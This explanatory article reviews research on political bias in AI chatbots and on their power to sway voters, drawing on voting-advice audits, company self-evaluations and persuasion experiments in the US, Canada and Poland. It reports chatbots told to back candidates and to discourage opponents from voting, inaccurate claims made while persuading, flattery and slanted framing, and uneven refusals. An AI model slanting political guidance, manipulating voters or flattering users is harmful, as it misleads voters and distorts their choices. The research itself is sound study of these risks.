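Here *xᵢ* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *zᵢⱼ* is the party's position according to a survey of political scientists, and *wᵢ* is how important the issue is to the voter. The recommended party is the one with the score closest to zero.

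An invented voter stands at 9 on immigration, 4 on taxes and 6 on climate, and rates the importance of these issues at 5, 3 and 1. Party A stands at 10, 6 and 8 on the same issues. Multiplying its distance from the voter on each issue by that issue's importance gives it a score of −(5 + 6 + 2) = −13. Party B stands at 7, 4 and 6 and scores −10, so it is the better match. But if someone places Party B at 6 on immigration instead of 7, its score falls to −15 and the recommendation switches to Party A. Small disagreements about where a party stands can therefore change the advice.

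Gemini and the formula chose the same party for just under 70 per cent of respondents. However, Gemini recommended the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) to 29 per cent of respondents, compared with 19 or 20 per cent for the formula. It recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the formula, and hardly ever named the BSW, another small party. Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to people for whom the formula chose the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP.

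Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini's training text may have mentioned the much-discussed AfD more than smaller parties, or that Gemini may place the Christian Democrats further from anti-immigration voters than the experts do. They could not test either idea. The study covered only three issues, so it shows how Gemini handles a simplified voter, and the researchers submitted respondents in batches of 20, which no ordinary user would do. But for just over half the respondents, Gemini's choice was closer to their views than their actual vote was, and the gains were largest among people with little interest in politics.

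Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with established Dutch voting advice applications. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56 per cent of cases. One chatbot did so more than 80 per cent of the time. The chatbots almost never named some other parties, including the centre-right CDA, even for voters whose views matched those parties exactly. The problem mainly affected voters nearer the centre. A single left–right score could miss it, because the results for the two favoured parties could average out.

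### How the companies score themselves

AI companies have more access to their products than any outside auditor, but also a commercial interest in how those products are rated. For its October 2025 evaluation, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, wording the question on each topic five ways, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded its own and other models' answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to answer without good reason.

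The evaluation scored bias from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower than its predecessors. Answers showed little bias when questions were neutral and more when they were charged, and strongly liberal questions produced more bias than strongly conservative ones. The evaluation did not cover web search, the suspected source of the problem in Japan.

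OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed any sign of political bias. That figure includes responses on all subjects. If one response in a thousand were about politics, a rate just under 0.01 per cent would allow for bias in almost a tenth of the political ones. The estimate is hard to compare with the *Washington Post*'s 80 per cent, which came from a test using only political questions.

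Anthropic measures something narrower, even-handedness, which *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The company tests this with pairs of requests from opposite sides. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the 2025 version used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97 and xAI's Grok 4 at 96.

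In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It said the later Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed similarly to previous models on a broader category of prompts about "bias and integrity". Anthropic has published its method and test questions, so outsiders can repeat the measurement.

Neither company's headline score shows which side its models favour. A model that scores 95 per cent for even-handedness might favour the left in all the remaining cases, or the left in half of them and the right in the other half. The scores are useful for tracking whether a company's models improve by its own definition, but a voter who wants to know which party a chatbot favours needs separate scores for each side.

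### Neutral by whose standard?

Someone had to choose a standard for each of these measurements, and the standards are not interchangeable.

| Measurement | What counts as a lean | Who chose the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado's questionnaires | Answers that a political quiz scores as left or right | The authors of the quizzes |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's ratings | Answers that seem slanted to readers | The researchers, who left the judging to members of the American public |
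| Algorithms+Elections Project | Answers that favour one party's side | The researchers, who left the judging to two AI models |
| Miyazaki and Hall | Favouring one of several parties with similar positions | The researchers, using parties' own statements |
| Atkinson and Saproza | Departures from a matching formula | The researchers, using experts' placement of parties |
| The Dutch regulator's test | Departures from voters' best match | The regulator, using Dutch voting advice applications |
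| OpenAI | Five faults in an answer | OpenAI, with its own model as grader |
| Anthropic | Unequal treatment of paired requests | Anthropic, with Claude as the main grader |

People disagree about whether neutrality means balance or accuracy. If one user asks for the best case that vaccines cause autism and another asks for the best case that they do not, equally long and enthusiastic answers would be balanced, but the first would mislead its reader. OpenAI asks for balance only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". This avoids the vaccine problem, but somebody must then decide which viewpoints are legitimate. A conservative who thinks universities and newspapers lean left has reason to worry if an AI company relies on them to decide.

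That worry matters politically in the United States. Fortune (2025) discusses Anthropic's published scores in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Asking the public whether answers seem slanted avoids relying on experts or companies. But this method can mark a model down for stating an unpopular fact, and a panel of Americans may be little help in judging an answer about Japanese parties.

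Refusing to answer can also favour a side. In Japan, GPT-5 Mini refused to answer 38 per cent of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers, compared with 20 per cent of voters overall. Graders can disagree about evasive answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, acting as a second grader on 250 prompts, sometimes rated pairs of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

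When a chatbot gives voting advice, treating parties equally conflicts with serving voters well. A chatbot that recommended all eleven Japanese parties equally often would give many people poor matches. One that strictly followed voters' policy views would recommend parties with popular positions more often, and would still need a way to choose between parties with the same position. It would also need a rule for whether a candidate's honesty or a party's chance of entering government should count. Stanford FSI quotes Hall, who treats this as a separate problem from biased sources and says someone must decide how an AI should "translate a voter's values into political guidance in the first place".

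Personalisation raises the same difficulty. OpenAI says that a model may mirror a user's tone, but that its reasoning and coverage should stay neutral however slanted the question is. If this rule also covers what ChatGPT remembers, its answer to the Michigan Democrat broke the rule. The Democrat might reply that a good adviser should remember what a client cares about. The Princeton audit cannot settle this, because a score for partisan slant does not separate information relevant to a user's priorities from information that merely flatters the user's party.

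## Can a chatbot told to back a candidate change voting intentions?

An audit can show that a chatbot is politically biased, but not whether the bias influences voters. The best evidence on persuasion comes from experiments in which researchers told chatbots to take a side, and those chatbots do change people's stated voting intentions. The change was a percentage point or two in the 2024 US presidential race, and roughly three to four times as large in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

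### Six minutes with a partisan chatbot

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* recruited Americans from two online survey platforms in late August and early September 2024. The 2,306 who finished were 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents. Each marked a preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump). Half then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 19, and the other half chose a personal quality, such as integrity or competence. Everyone wrote a few sentences about why their choice mattered and how Harris and Trump differed on it.

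Each participant talked with a randomly assigned chatbot that backed either Harris or Trump. The chatbot's instructions included the participant's ratings and written answers, so even its first message could address that person's reasons. The chatbot combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with a web-search model from Perplexity and was told to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". The conversation had three rounds and took about six minutes.

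The chatbot's second task was to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and to talk the other candidate's supporters out of voting, for instance by pointing out that one vote would not decide the result.

On average, people who had talked to the Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the Harris chatbot, with a margin of error from 2.0 to 3.7 points. Lin and colleagues had registered this analysis in advance, which stops researchers from picking the most flattering analysis after seeing the data. Their figures imply a gap of about 3.8 points after conversations about policy and 1.9 after conversations about personal qualities.

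Stated votes moved too. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris if the election were held that day was 3.1 percentage points higher after the Harris chatbot than after the Trump chatbot. The share choosing Trump was 2.2 points higher after the Trump chatbot than after the Harris one. (The researchers added this analysis later, so it deserves a little less weight.)

The attempt to keep opponents at home did not significantly change their stated likelihood of voting. That likelihood rose by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 among Harris supporters, although at least half of these supporters had already put theirs at 100 per cent.

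### Why the published figures differ

Lin and colleagues also compared people's answers before and after the conversation, and found smaller effects than when they compared the two groups. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who talked to the Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the Trump chatbot.

The 3.1-point gap between the groups is larger than Harris's 2.1-point gain in one group because it also includes her loss in the other, which must have been about one point. A campaign deciding whether to build a chatbot would care more about the 2.1-point gain, although that figure, unlike the gap, could include changes that the chatbot did not cause.

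The chatbot backing Harris gained her a net total of about 25 stated votes among 1,174 participants, and the one backing Trump gained him about 16 among 1,132. Some of those votes may have come from people who had previously said they would abstain or choose a third candidate.

By the same reasoning, the headline gap of 2.9 points in candidate preference means that participants moved about half that, 1.4 points, on average, towards the candidate their chatbot backed. Vargiu and Nai wrote in their commentary that the conversations increased support for a candidate by around two to three points, which is too high for the average participant.

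Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters who talked to the Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him, while Trump voters who talked to the Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. These figures are higher than averages that include people who already agreed with their chatbot, because those people barely moved.

The two figures also appear to be swapped. Trump voters probably moved by almost four points and Harris voters by 2.3. In the peer review file, the researchers say that the Trump chatbot was, if anything, the less effective of the two. Their regression also supports this reading, with a gap between the chatbots of about 3.7 points among people who initially leaned well towards Trump and 2.1 among those who leaned well towards Harris. Neither chatbot had much effect on its own candidate's supporters, so the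 Harris chatbot must have produced most of the gap among Trump supporters.

### Canada, Poland and a vote on psychedelics

In the experiment on Canada's 2025 federal election, 1,530 people talked to a chatbot that backed either the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, or the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, 2,118 people talked to one that backed either the centrist presidential candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, or his right-wing opponent, Karol Nawrocki. All participants discussed policy, and the chatbots no longer tried to discourage anyone from voting.

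| Election | Gap in preference between the two chatbots' groups | Average shift in preference from before to after | Gap in stated votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 points | About 1.4 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 points | 4.6 towards Carney, 5.2 towards Poilievre | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 9.9 points | 5.2 towards either candidate | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

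The Canadian and Polish figures in the table come only from the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles who talked to chatbots with the standard instructions. The other participants counted in the totals talked to chatbots with altered instructions.

Science News reports that Canadians and Poles moved roughly ten points when a chatbot backed the candidate they liked less. The average shift could still be five points because it includes supporters who had little room to move. When the researchers asked Poles about a runoff between the two candidates, the gaps in stated votes grew to 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki. This may be because a runoff forces people who prefer a minor candidate to pick one of the two.

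Lin and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the smaller American effects. Americans had already heard a lot about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. The United States has a two-party contest, while Canadians and Poles had more parties to choose from. And the American chatbot's instructions may have muddled its message, since it had to recommend a candidate to that candidate's opponents while also giving them reasons not to vote.

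A fourth experiment lends some support to the first reason. Shortly before the November 2024 election, about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs with a chatbot. Unlike the other experiments, this one had a neutral comparison group, whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong opponents of legalisation who heard the case for it ended up 14.8 points closer to "yes" than strong opponents who heard about cats. Strong supporters who heard the case against it ended up 5.6 points closer to "no" than strong supporters who heard about cats. Among people in the middle, those who heard the case for legalisation ended up 22.7 points closer to "yes" than those who heard the case against it.

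Americans' views can evidently shift a lot when the subject is unfamiliar. But a question about psychedelics also has no party label or famous candidate attached, so the experiment cannot show that unfamiliarity alone caused the shift. It does suggest that a chatbot would have more influence on votes for a ballot measure or an obscure local race than on votes for president.

### Take away the facts

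In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots to argue without facts or evidence. The gap in candidate preference fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. In one sample of the Canadian output, the chatbot compares Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, then to a skilled gardener.

This instruction banned rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking as well as facts. One reviewer called it "extremely lobotomizing" and doubted that it could produce anything meaningful. Lin and colleagues replied that the chatbot still made arguments, using stories, warmth and enthusiasm instead of evidence, and they published samples, which are coherent but vague. However, the chatbot lost both its facts and its ability to answer objections, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

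Other changes made less difference. Polish participants moved about as far when the chatbot gave everyone generic arguments instead of addressing their personal concerns. The same was true when the researchers cut all their advice on how to persuade and told the chatbot only which candidate to back. The chatbots were still polite and factual with this bare instruction, although Nai and Vargiu, as reviewers, had objected that they behaved this way only because they were told to. A campaign would therefore not need much skill to get similar results.

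Some of the chatbots' factual claims were inaccurate. The researchers had a Perplexity model with web access rate the chatbots' statements from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The Trump chatbot's statements scored 22.5 points lower, on average, than the Harris chatbot's. Chatbots backing the right-wing candidate also scored lower in Canada, by about 5 points, and in Poland, by about 6. Vargiu and Nai describe right-leaning chatbots as "substantially more inaccurate" across countries, but that description fits the American result better than the other two.

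To check whether the model doing the rating was itself biased against Trump, Lin and colleagues compared its ratings of 207 online articles with those of three professional fact-checkers. Its ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' average more closely than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. They also showed its verdicts on 80 of the chatbots' statements to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average leaned towards agreeing with every verdict. When they had 12 other language models write opening arguments for the two candidates, the arguments for Trump again scored lower.

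Some of the ratings still involve judgement. The Trump chatbot told one participant that Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs had led to substantial growth. This scored 25 out of 100, partly because the growth had continued a trend from the Obama years. The Harris chatbot received the same score for calling her commitment to healthcare and immigration reform unwavering when she had changed several positions. A fact-checker could reasonably have judged either statement one-sided rather than false and scored it higher.

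The less accurate Trump chatbot was no more persuasive than the Harris one, so inaccuracy did not seem to help. But the experiment did not assign accuracy at random, so it cannot rule out that false claims persuade in some conversations and backfire in others.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another?

A much larger British study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, varied the chatbots. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on an issue from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for a set position. A control group had no such conversation. The study measured opinions on issues, not voting intentions, so its results can't be compared with the shifts in stated votes.

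A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. By that estimate, training with a hundred times the computing of the study's best models, which date from May 2025 or earlier, would raise an effect of 10.6 points by only about 3.2.

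Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), both thought to be much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by 8.6 points. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training (the second round of training). A routine update can therefore change a chatbot's persuasiveness by several points, and results for the models of 2024 and 2025 may overestimate or underestimate the persuasiveness of the ones people use now.

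Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models specifically to persuade. Training them to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations brought no significant gain. A more effective method had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for two freely available models, but only about 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8 for commercial ones.

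Tailoring the argument to the person, a common fear about AI in campaigns, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. This is consistent with the Polish result.

Filling the conversation with information had a larger effect. The researchers gave the chatbots one of eight instructions, chosen at random. An instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points, while an instruction to supply facts and evidence moved them by almost 11. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective. Along with the Canadian and Polish experiments, in which chatbots were less persuasive without facts, these results are strong evidence that chatbots persuade mainly through the information they give.

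But chatbots that made more claims were less accurate. Science News reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to 60 per cent when it was told to favour facts over other tactics. David Rand of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a senior researcher on both studies, said that a chatbot that needs a huge number of facts will eventually "run out of good ones".

According to Vargiu and Nai, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective settings would move opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. That chatbot would also be among the least accurate. These shifts are large, but they are on single issues, many of which people may have thought little about, and a voter can change their mind about one policy and still back the same party.

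### Advertisements and human persuaders

Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, and conclude that persuasion by AI "operates on a different scale". That seems fair for Canada and Poland. In the American presidential race, however, the fairest comparison is with the before-and-after changes in stated votes, which were 2.1 and 1.4 points. These are larger than an advertisement's effect, but not on a different scale. Lin and colleagues concede that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the American race.

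The comparison also doesn't account for time. A campaign could show a voter several short advertisements in the time a six-minute conversation takes. But a voter can leave the room during an advertisement, while someone typing replies must be paying at least some attention.

Human persuaders are a closer match, because they too can listen and answer. But the experiments in the three elections had no human persuader for comparison, so we can't tell from them whether a chatbot would do better than a trained volunteer who had the same six minutes with the same voters. When reviewers asked what made conversation special, Lin and colleagues cited research in which canvassers' conversations with voters had large and lasting effects. They also cited a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues as evidence that AI can outperform humans at persuasion. However, the canvassing research they knew of dealt with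 prejudice and policy issues, not the choice of a president.

One reviewer suggested that people might be persuaded by a chatbot because they consider machines more objective than humans. The researchers thought this unlikely and cited several experiments on source labels, including the one in which Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label made no significant difference. If the researchers are right, a human who could recall as many relevant facts as quickly might be just as persuasive.

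### What the referees objected to

The reviewers broadly admired the work, and all of them eventually supported publication. Their most important objection was about who took part. One reviewer wrote that people on a survey platform who agree to talk to a chatbot for several minutes may be unusually open to its arguments, and that distraction, cynicism or reluctance could weaken the effect in a real campaign. Lin and colleagues accepted this and added to the paper that getting voters to engage with such a chatbot, especially supporters of the other side, would be "a major challenge".

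Another reviewer worried about people who dropped out. Of the 2,457 Americans who completed the opening questions, 151 did not finish the study. They were no more likely to have been in one group than the other, so the comparison between the groups is probably sound. But the software saved only complete conversations, and the researchers could not see when people had left. Some may have quit as soon as the chatbot mentioned a candidate they opposed, and a campaign chatbot would struggle to reach voters like that.

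One reviewer thought the researchers might be overreaching by drawing conclusions about elections from small shifts. The researchers responded by pointing to changes in stated votes, including shifts of roughly ten points among initial opponents in Canada and Poland. These changes are good evidence that the movement was not confined to firm partisans. They do not address the reviewer's other point, that many messages compete for attention in a national election, because no rival campaign replied to the chatbot during the experiment. Another reviewer asked for a separate analysis of people who crossed the midpoint, which the researchers did not supply.

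Researchers who run dozens of tests will find some significant results by chance, so one reviewer asked for a statistical correction. Lin and colleagues first replied that they didn't need one because they had planned their main tests in advance, but they later added it. The main results remained significant. Only a comparison between strong supporters and strong opponents of legalising psychedelics did not.

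One of the reviewers thought the results could be read as mildly reassuring because the chatbots had been polite and fairly accurate, unlike some cable news, social media and opinionated relatives. The researchers accepted the point and replaced a warning of a threat to democracy with a statement that the technology is likely to play an "important role".

Outsiders cannot easily check the conversations, because the researchers published their numerical data but not the transcripts, which someone could use to train a more persuasive chatbot. To avoid influencing real votes, they told participants the experiment's purpose before election day, so the study contains no evidence of how anyone voted. When they contacted the Americans again a month or more later, about a third of the initial effect remained.

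### A test under orders

Everyone in these election experiments knew they were talking to an AI, but the published accounts differ on whether they knew it would try to persuade them. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a Nature Asia press release, says they did. According to the paper's supplementary material, however, participants in the American experiment were told beforehand that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental", and learned only afterwards that it had been instructed to change their minds.

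The supplement is the better source because it describes the procedure in detail. Participants received no warning at the start, though many must have noticed within three rounds that the chatbot kept praising one candidate. The lack of warning makes their situation a little more like that of a voter at home, who also tends to assume that a chatbot is neutral.

Unlike a participant in an experiment, a voter at home usually starts the conversation, chooses the subject and can change it. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University who studies persuasion, told Science News that steering could also be harder to spot than in an experiment. He imagined someone asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

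Everyday use could have the larger effect if hundreds of slightly slanted answers add up over a year. We can't estimate this from the experiments, because every political chatbot in them was instructed to win people over. Even the Polish chatbot that received no advice on persuasion had a candidate to promote.

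## Does a bias that users are not told about move them, and do warnings help?

People's opinions move towards a chatbot's political bias even when nobody has told them about it. When researchers secretly gave a chatbot a political side, the shifts were often large, though mostly on subjects that participants knew little about. The shifts were small in two experiments that came closer to testing a chatbot's default lean. When a chatbot has instructions to persuade, warnings reduce its influence by roughly a quarter to a half, but the researchers who tested warnings did not try them on a default lean.

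### Five exchanges about Biden and Trump

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, appear to have been the first to test whether a default lean affects voters. They began by having 18 language models each cast 100 mock votes between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Sixteen chose Biden every time. The models also refused to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for Trump's. For three models, they also tested a version from before the second round of training, and these versions leaned less towards Biden on average.

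In May and June 2024, while Biden was still running, 695 registered voters each had five exchanges with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 3 70B or OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Before and after the conversation, they divided 100 points between Biden and Trump to show how far they leaned towards each. The researchers counted anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as that candidate's voter, and anyone who split the points evenly as neutral.

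| Before the conversation | Biden afterwards | Neutral afterwards | Trump afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 317 Biden voters | 312 | 5 | 0 |
| 66 neutral participants | 16 | 48 | 2 |
| 312 Trump voters | 5 | 8 | 299 |

Biden's lead grew from 5 votes to 32, or from 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of the participants. Almost a quarter of the neutral group moved to Biden, but that was only 16 people. Former Trump voters added slightly more to his lead, because each one who switched to Biden widened it by two votes.

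A margin moves faster than a candidate's share of the vote. Biden's share rose by 2.3 points, from 45.6 to 47.9 per cent. That is close to the 2.1 points that Harris gained in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, where the chatbot had orders to win votes for her. (Neither figure comes from a comparison between groups, and the conversations differed in length and content.)

Someone who went from 50 points for Biden to 51 would count as a new Biden voter, which could exaggerate the change. But the 16 neutral participants who moved to Biden gave him an average of 68 points afterwards. When the researchers treated everyone between 40 and 60 as neutral, the margin still grew from 0.3 to 3.7 per cent.

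### Did the lean cause the shift?

Answering questions about politics can change a person's view even without a chatbot. After one participant said that writing down their thoughts had made them more confident in their position, Potter and colleagues had another 240 people write about the economy, healthcare, immigration and foreign policy on their own. After adjustment for starting preferences, chatbot users ended up closer to Biden than this group did, by 1.5 points with Llama, 1.7 with Claude and 2.3 with GPT-4. Writing alone therefore cannot explain the shift in preference. However, the increase in the margin from 0.7 to 4.6 per cent compares the chatbot groups only with themselves before the conversations, not with the people who wrote on their own.

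Assignment to the writing and chatbot groups was not fully random. Most of the writing group took part on 6 and 7 June, while the chatbot groups took part on 17–19 May and 21 June. A jury convicted Trump of falsifying business records on 30 May, between the first chatbot conversations and the first writing sessions. The news may have changed who signed up or how firmly they held their views, though it cannot have changed anyone's mind during a session.

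The comparison also can't separate the effect of the lean from that of everything else a chatbot provides. The writing group received no information, whereas the other participants got facts, replies to their arguments and often agreement. To isolate the lean, the researchers would have needed a neutral chatbot. Their other results are mixed. Among neutral participants, those who received more pro-Biden answers moved further towards him. But the average shift was largest with GPT-4, whose answers favoured Biden least, and smallest with Llama, whose answers favoured him most, though these differences are well within the margin of error. Participants also felt slightly warmer towards both candidates afterwards.

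Nobody told participants about the chatbot's lean, but some spotted it and reacted against it. One Trump supporter complained, "Your AI sounded like a democrat." Of the 312 Trump supporters, 58 moved away from him and 15 moved closer.

Potter and colleagues also told the chatbots to lead the discussion, keep it on a comparison of Biden and Trump, and include their "own subjective thoughts" in every response. They didn't tell the chatbots which candidate to prefer, so the direction of the lean came from the models. But OpenAI's evaluation counts it as a fault when a chatbot offers its own political opinions, so the study tested a default lean in unusually outspoken chatbots.

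### Summaries of a strike and a protest

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to looking up a fact. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led American universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read factually accurate summaries that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written with its default framing, a liberal framing or a conservative one. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

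Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57 (an effect of 0.14 standard deviations). That is as if one reader in ten had moved one step in a liberal direction. The liberal framing raised the average by 0.21 points (0.28 standard deviations), about twice as much as the default summaries did, and the conservative framing lowered it by 0.11 points (0.13 standard deviations).

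The default effect is fragile. It was statistically significant in the whole sample, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The smaller size of these groups could explain that, because it makes an effect harder to detect. But a further analysis by Shu and colleagues moderately favoured no default effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect in the whole sample.

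Wikipedia also chooses what to emphasize, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o or Wikipedia is further from neutral. It does show what may happen when someone asks a chatbot instead of reading an encyclopedia, a realistic alternative. The researchers had told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher, but the liberal framing persisted when they dropped that instruction and appeared in summaries of many similar events.

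In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects "modest" but says they "could compound" if someone often asks chatbots for facts. The experiment did not test this, because participants read only two summaries. Frequent users might also grow used to a source's slant or forget most of what they read.

### When the bias is a hidden instruction

Shifts were larger in experiments where researchers secretly instructed a chatbot to take a side. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans do two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers randomly assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version. Participants knew only that they would be using an AI language model.

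The software attached a hidden instruction to every message. The conservative version instructed the model to respond as a "radical right US Republican", gave it a position on the topic, and banned words such as "Republican" and "conservative". The liberal version did the same for a "radical left US Democrat". Neither version instructed the model to change anyone's mind. The bias was still instructed, though, and a radical partisan is a much stronger treatment than the default lean of a commercial chatbot.

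Fisher and colleagues chose obscure topics for the first task. Liberals tend to support some of them, such as the Lacey Act of 1900 (a wildlife protection law), while conservatives tend to support others, such as covenant marriage (which makes divorce harder). Participants gave their opinion, asked the chatbot at least three questions and gave their opinion again. Four out of five began by asking what the topic was.

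The table compares people who used a biased chatbot with people of the same party who used the neutral one. It shows the first group's odds of shifting in the biased chatbot's direction divided by the second group's odds, so 1 means no difference. These ratios were calculated from the published regression results.

| Participants and topic | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, topics that conservatives support | 2.3 | 2.7 |
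| Republicans, topics that conservatives support | 2.2 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Democrats, topics that liberals support | 1.0 (not significant) | 4.2 |
| Republicans, topics that liberals support | 0.8 (not significant) | 4.1 |

On topics that liberals support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one because the neutral chatbot also moved both parties in a liberal direction. This may be because a plain description of wildlife protection makes most people like it, or because the instruction to be neutral left some of the model's default lean in place. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it shows how hard it is to build a neutral chatbot for comparison.

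In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing spare funds between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a split, got the chatbot's advice and then made a final decision. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved about 8 per cent of the money out of education and welfare. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot moved about 8 per cent into them, mostly from public safety. Twelve of the 16 comparisons with the neutral chatbot were statistically significant.

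These are big changes after a short exchange, but they may not carry over to a voter who has backed the same party for decades. Someone playing a mayor has little to lose by taking advice, and almost half the participants asked the chatbot directly for its opinion.

The liberal and conservative chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques, but the conservative one emphasised security and the liberal one emphasised fairness. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested emphasis on its own. They gave three versions of GPT-4 Turbo the same accurate facts about American defence spending. One framed the facts to favour a cut, one to favour an increase, and one was neutral. The 336 participants moved significantly in the direction of the framing, so a chatbot can shift opinions without saying anything false.

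Wise and colleagues also found signs of a backlash. A third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured a cut, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured an increase, some of them by taking a more extreme position than before. But people also change their answers when nobody is trying to persuade them, so these counts do not show how many people the chatbots pushed in the opposite direction. The researchers also left out 178 of the 514 people they recruited, because those people did not complete the study. Some of them may have quit because the chatbot annoyed them.

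A chatbot can flatter its user as well as slant its information. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested both with ranked-choice voting, a little-known policy in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Participants received AI search results that either favoured or opposed the policy, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own. People who already knew of ranked-choice voting were harder to influence, which fits the pattern of larger shifts on unfamiliar subjects. The flattery is closer to ordinary chatbot behaviour than the slant, which the researchers introduced.

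People who never open a chatbot may still read AI-written text at the top of a search page. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that, compared with a page without a summary, summaries stressing the benefits of a debated topic made readers' attitudes more favorable, and summaries stressing its harms made them less favorable. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle.

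### Does it help to notice the bias?

After the tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the model had been biased. Of those who had used a biased version, 54 per cent answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". The researchers found no significant difference in influence between these people and those who had missed the bias.

Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people seemed slightly less affected by the bias, but the evidence is thin. The difference was statistically significant for Democrats on topics that conservatives support, and close to significant in two parts of the budget task. The researchers call the finding a hypothesis for others to test, because people who know about AI also differ in other ways. In this sample, the Democrats among them were younger and the Republicans were better educated.

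The analysis may not show that AI knowledge protects people from a chatbot's bias. Fisher and colleagues describe adding AI knowledge to their regression as a control variable. This can show whether knowledgeable Democrats shifted in a more liberal direction than other Democrats, whichever chatbot they used, but not whether a biased chatbot had less effect on them. Goodman's survey also needed that last comparison.

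### Telling people before they start

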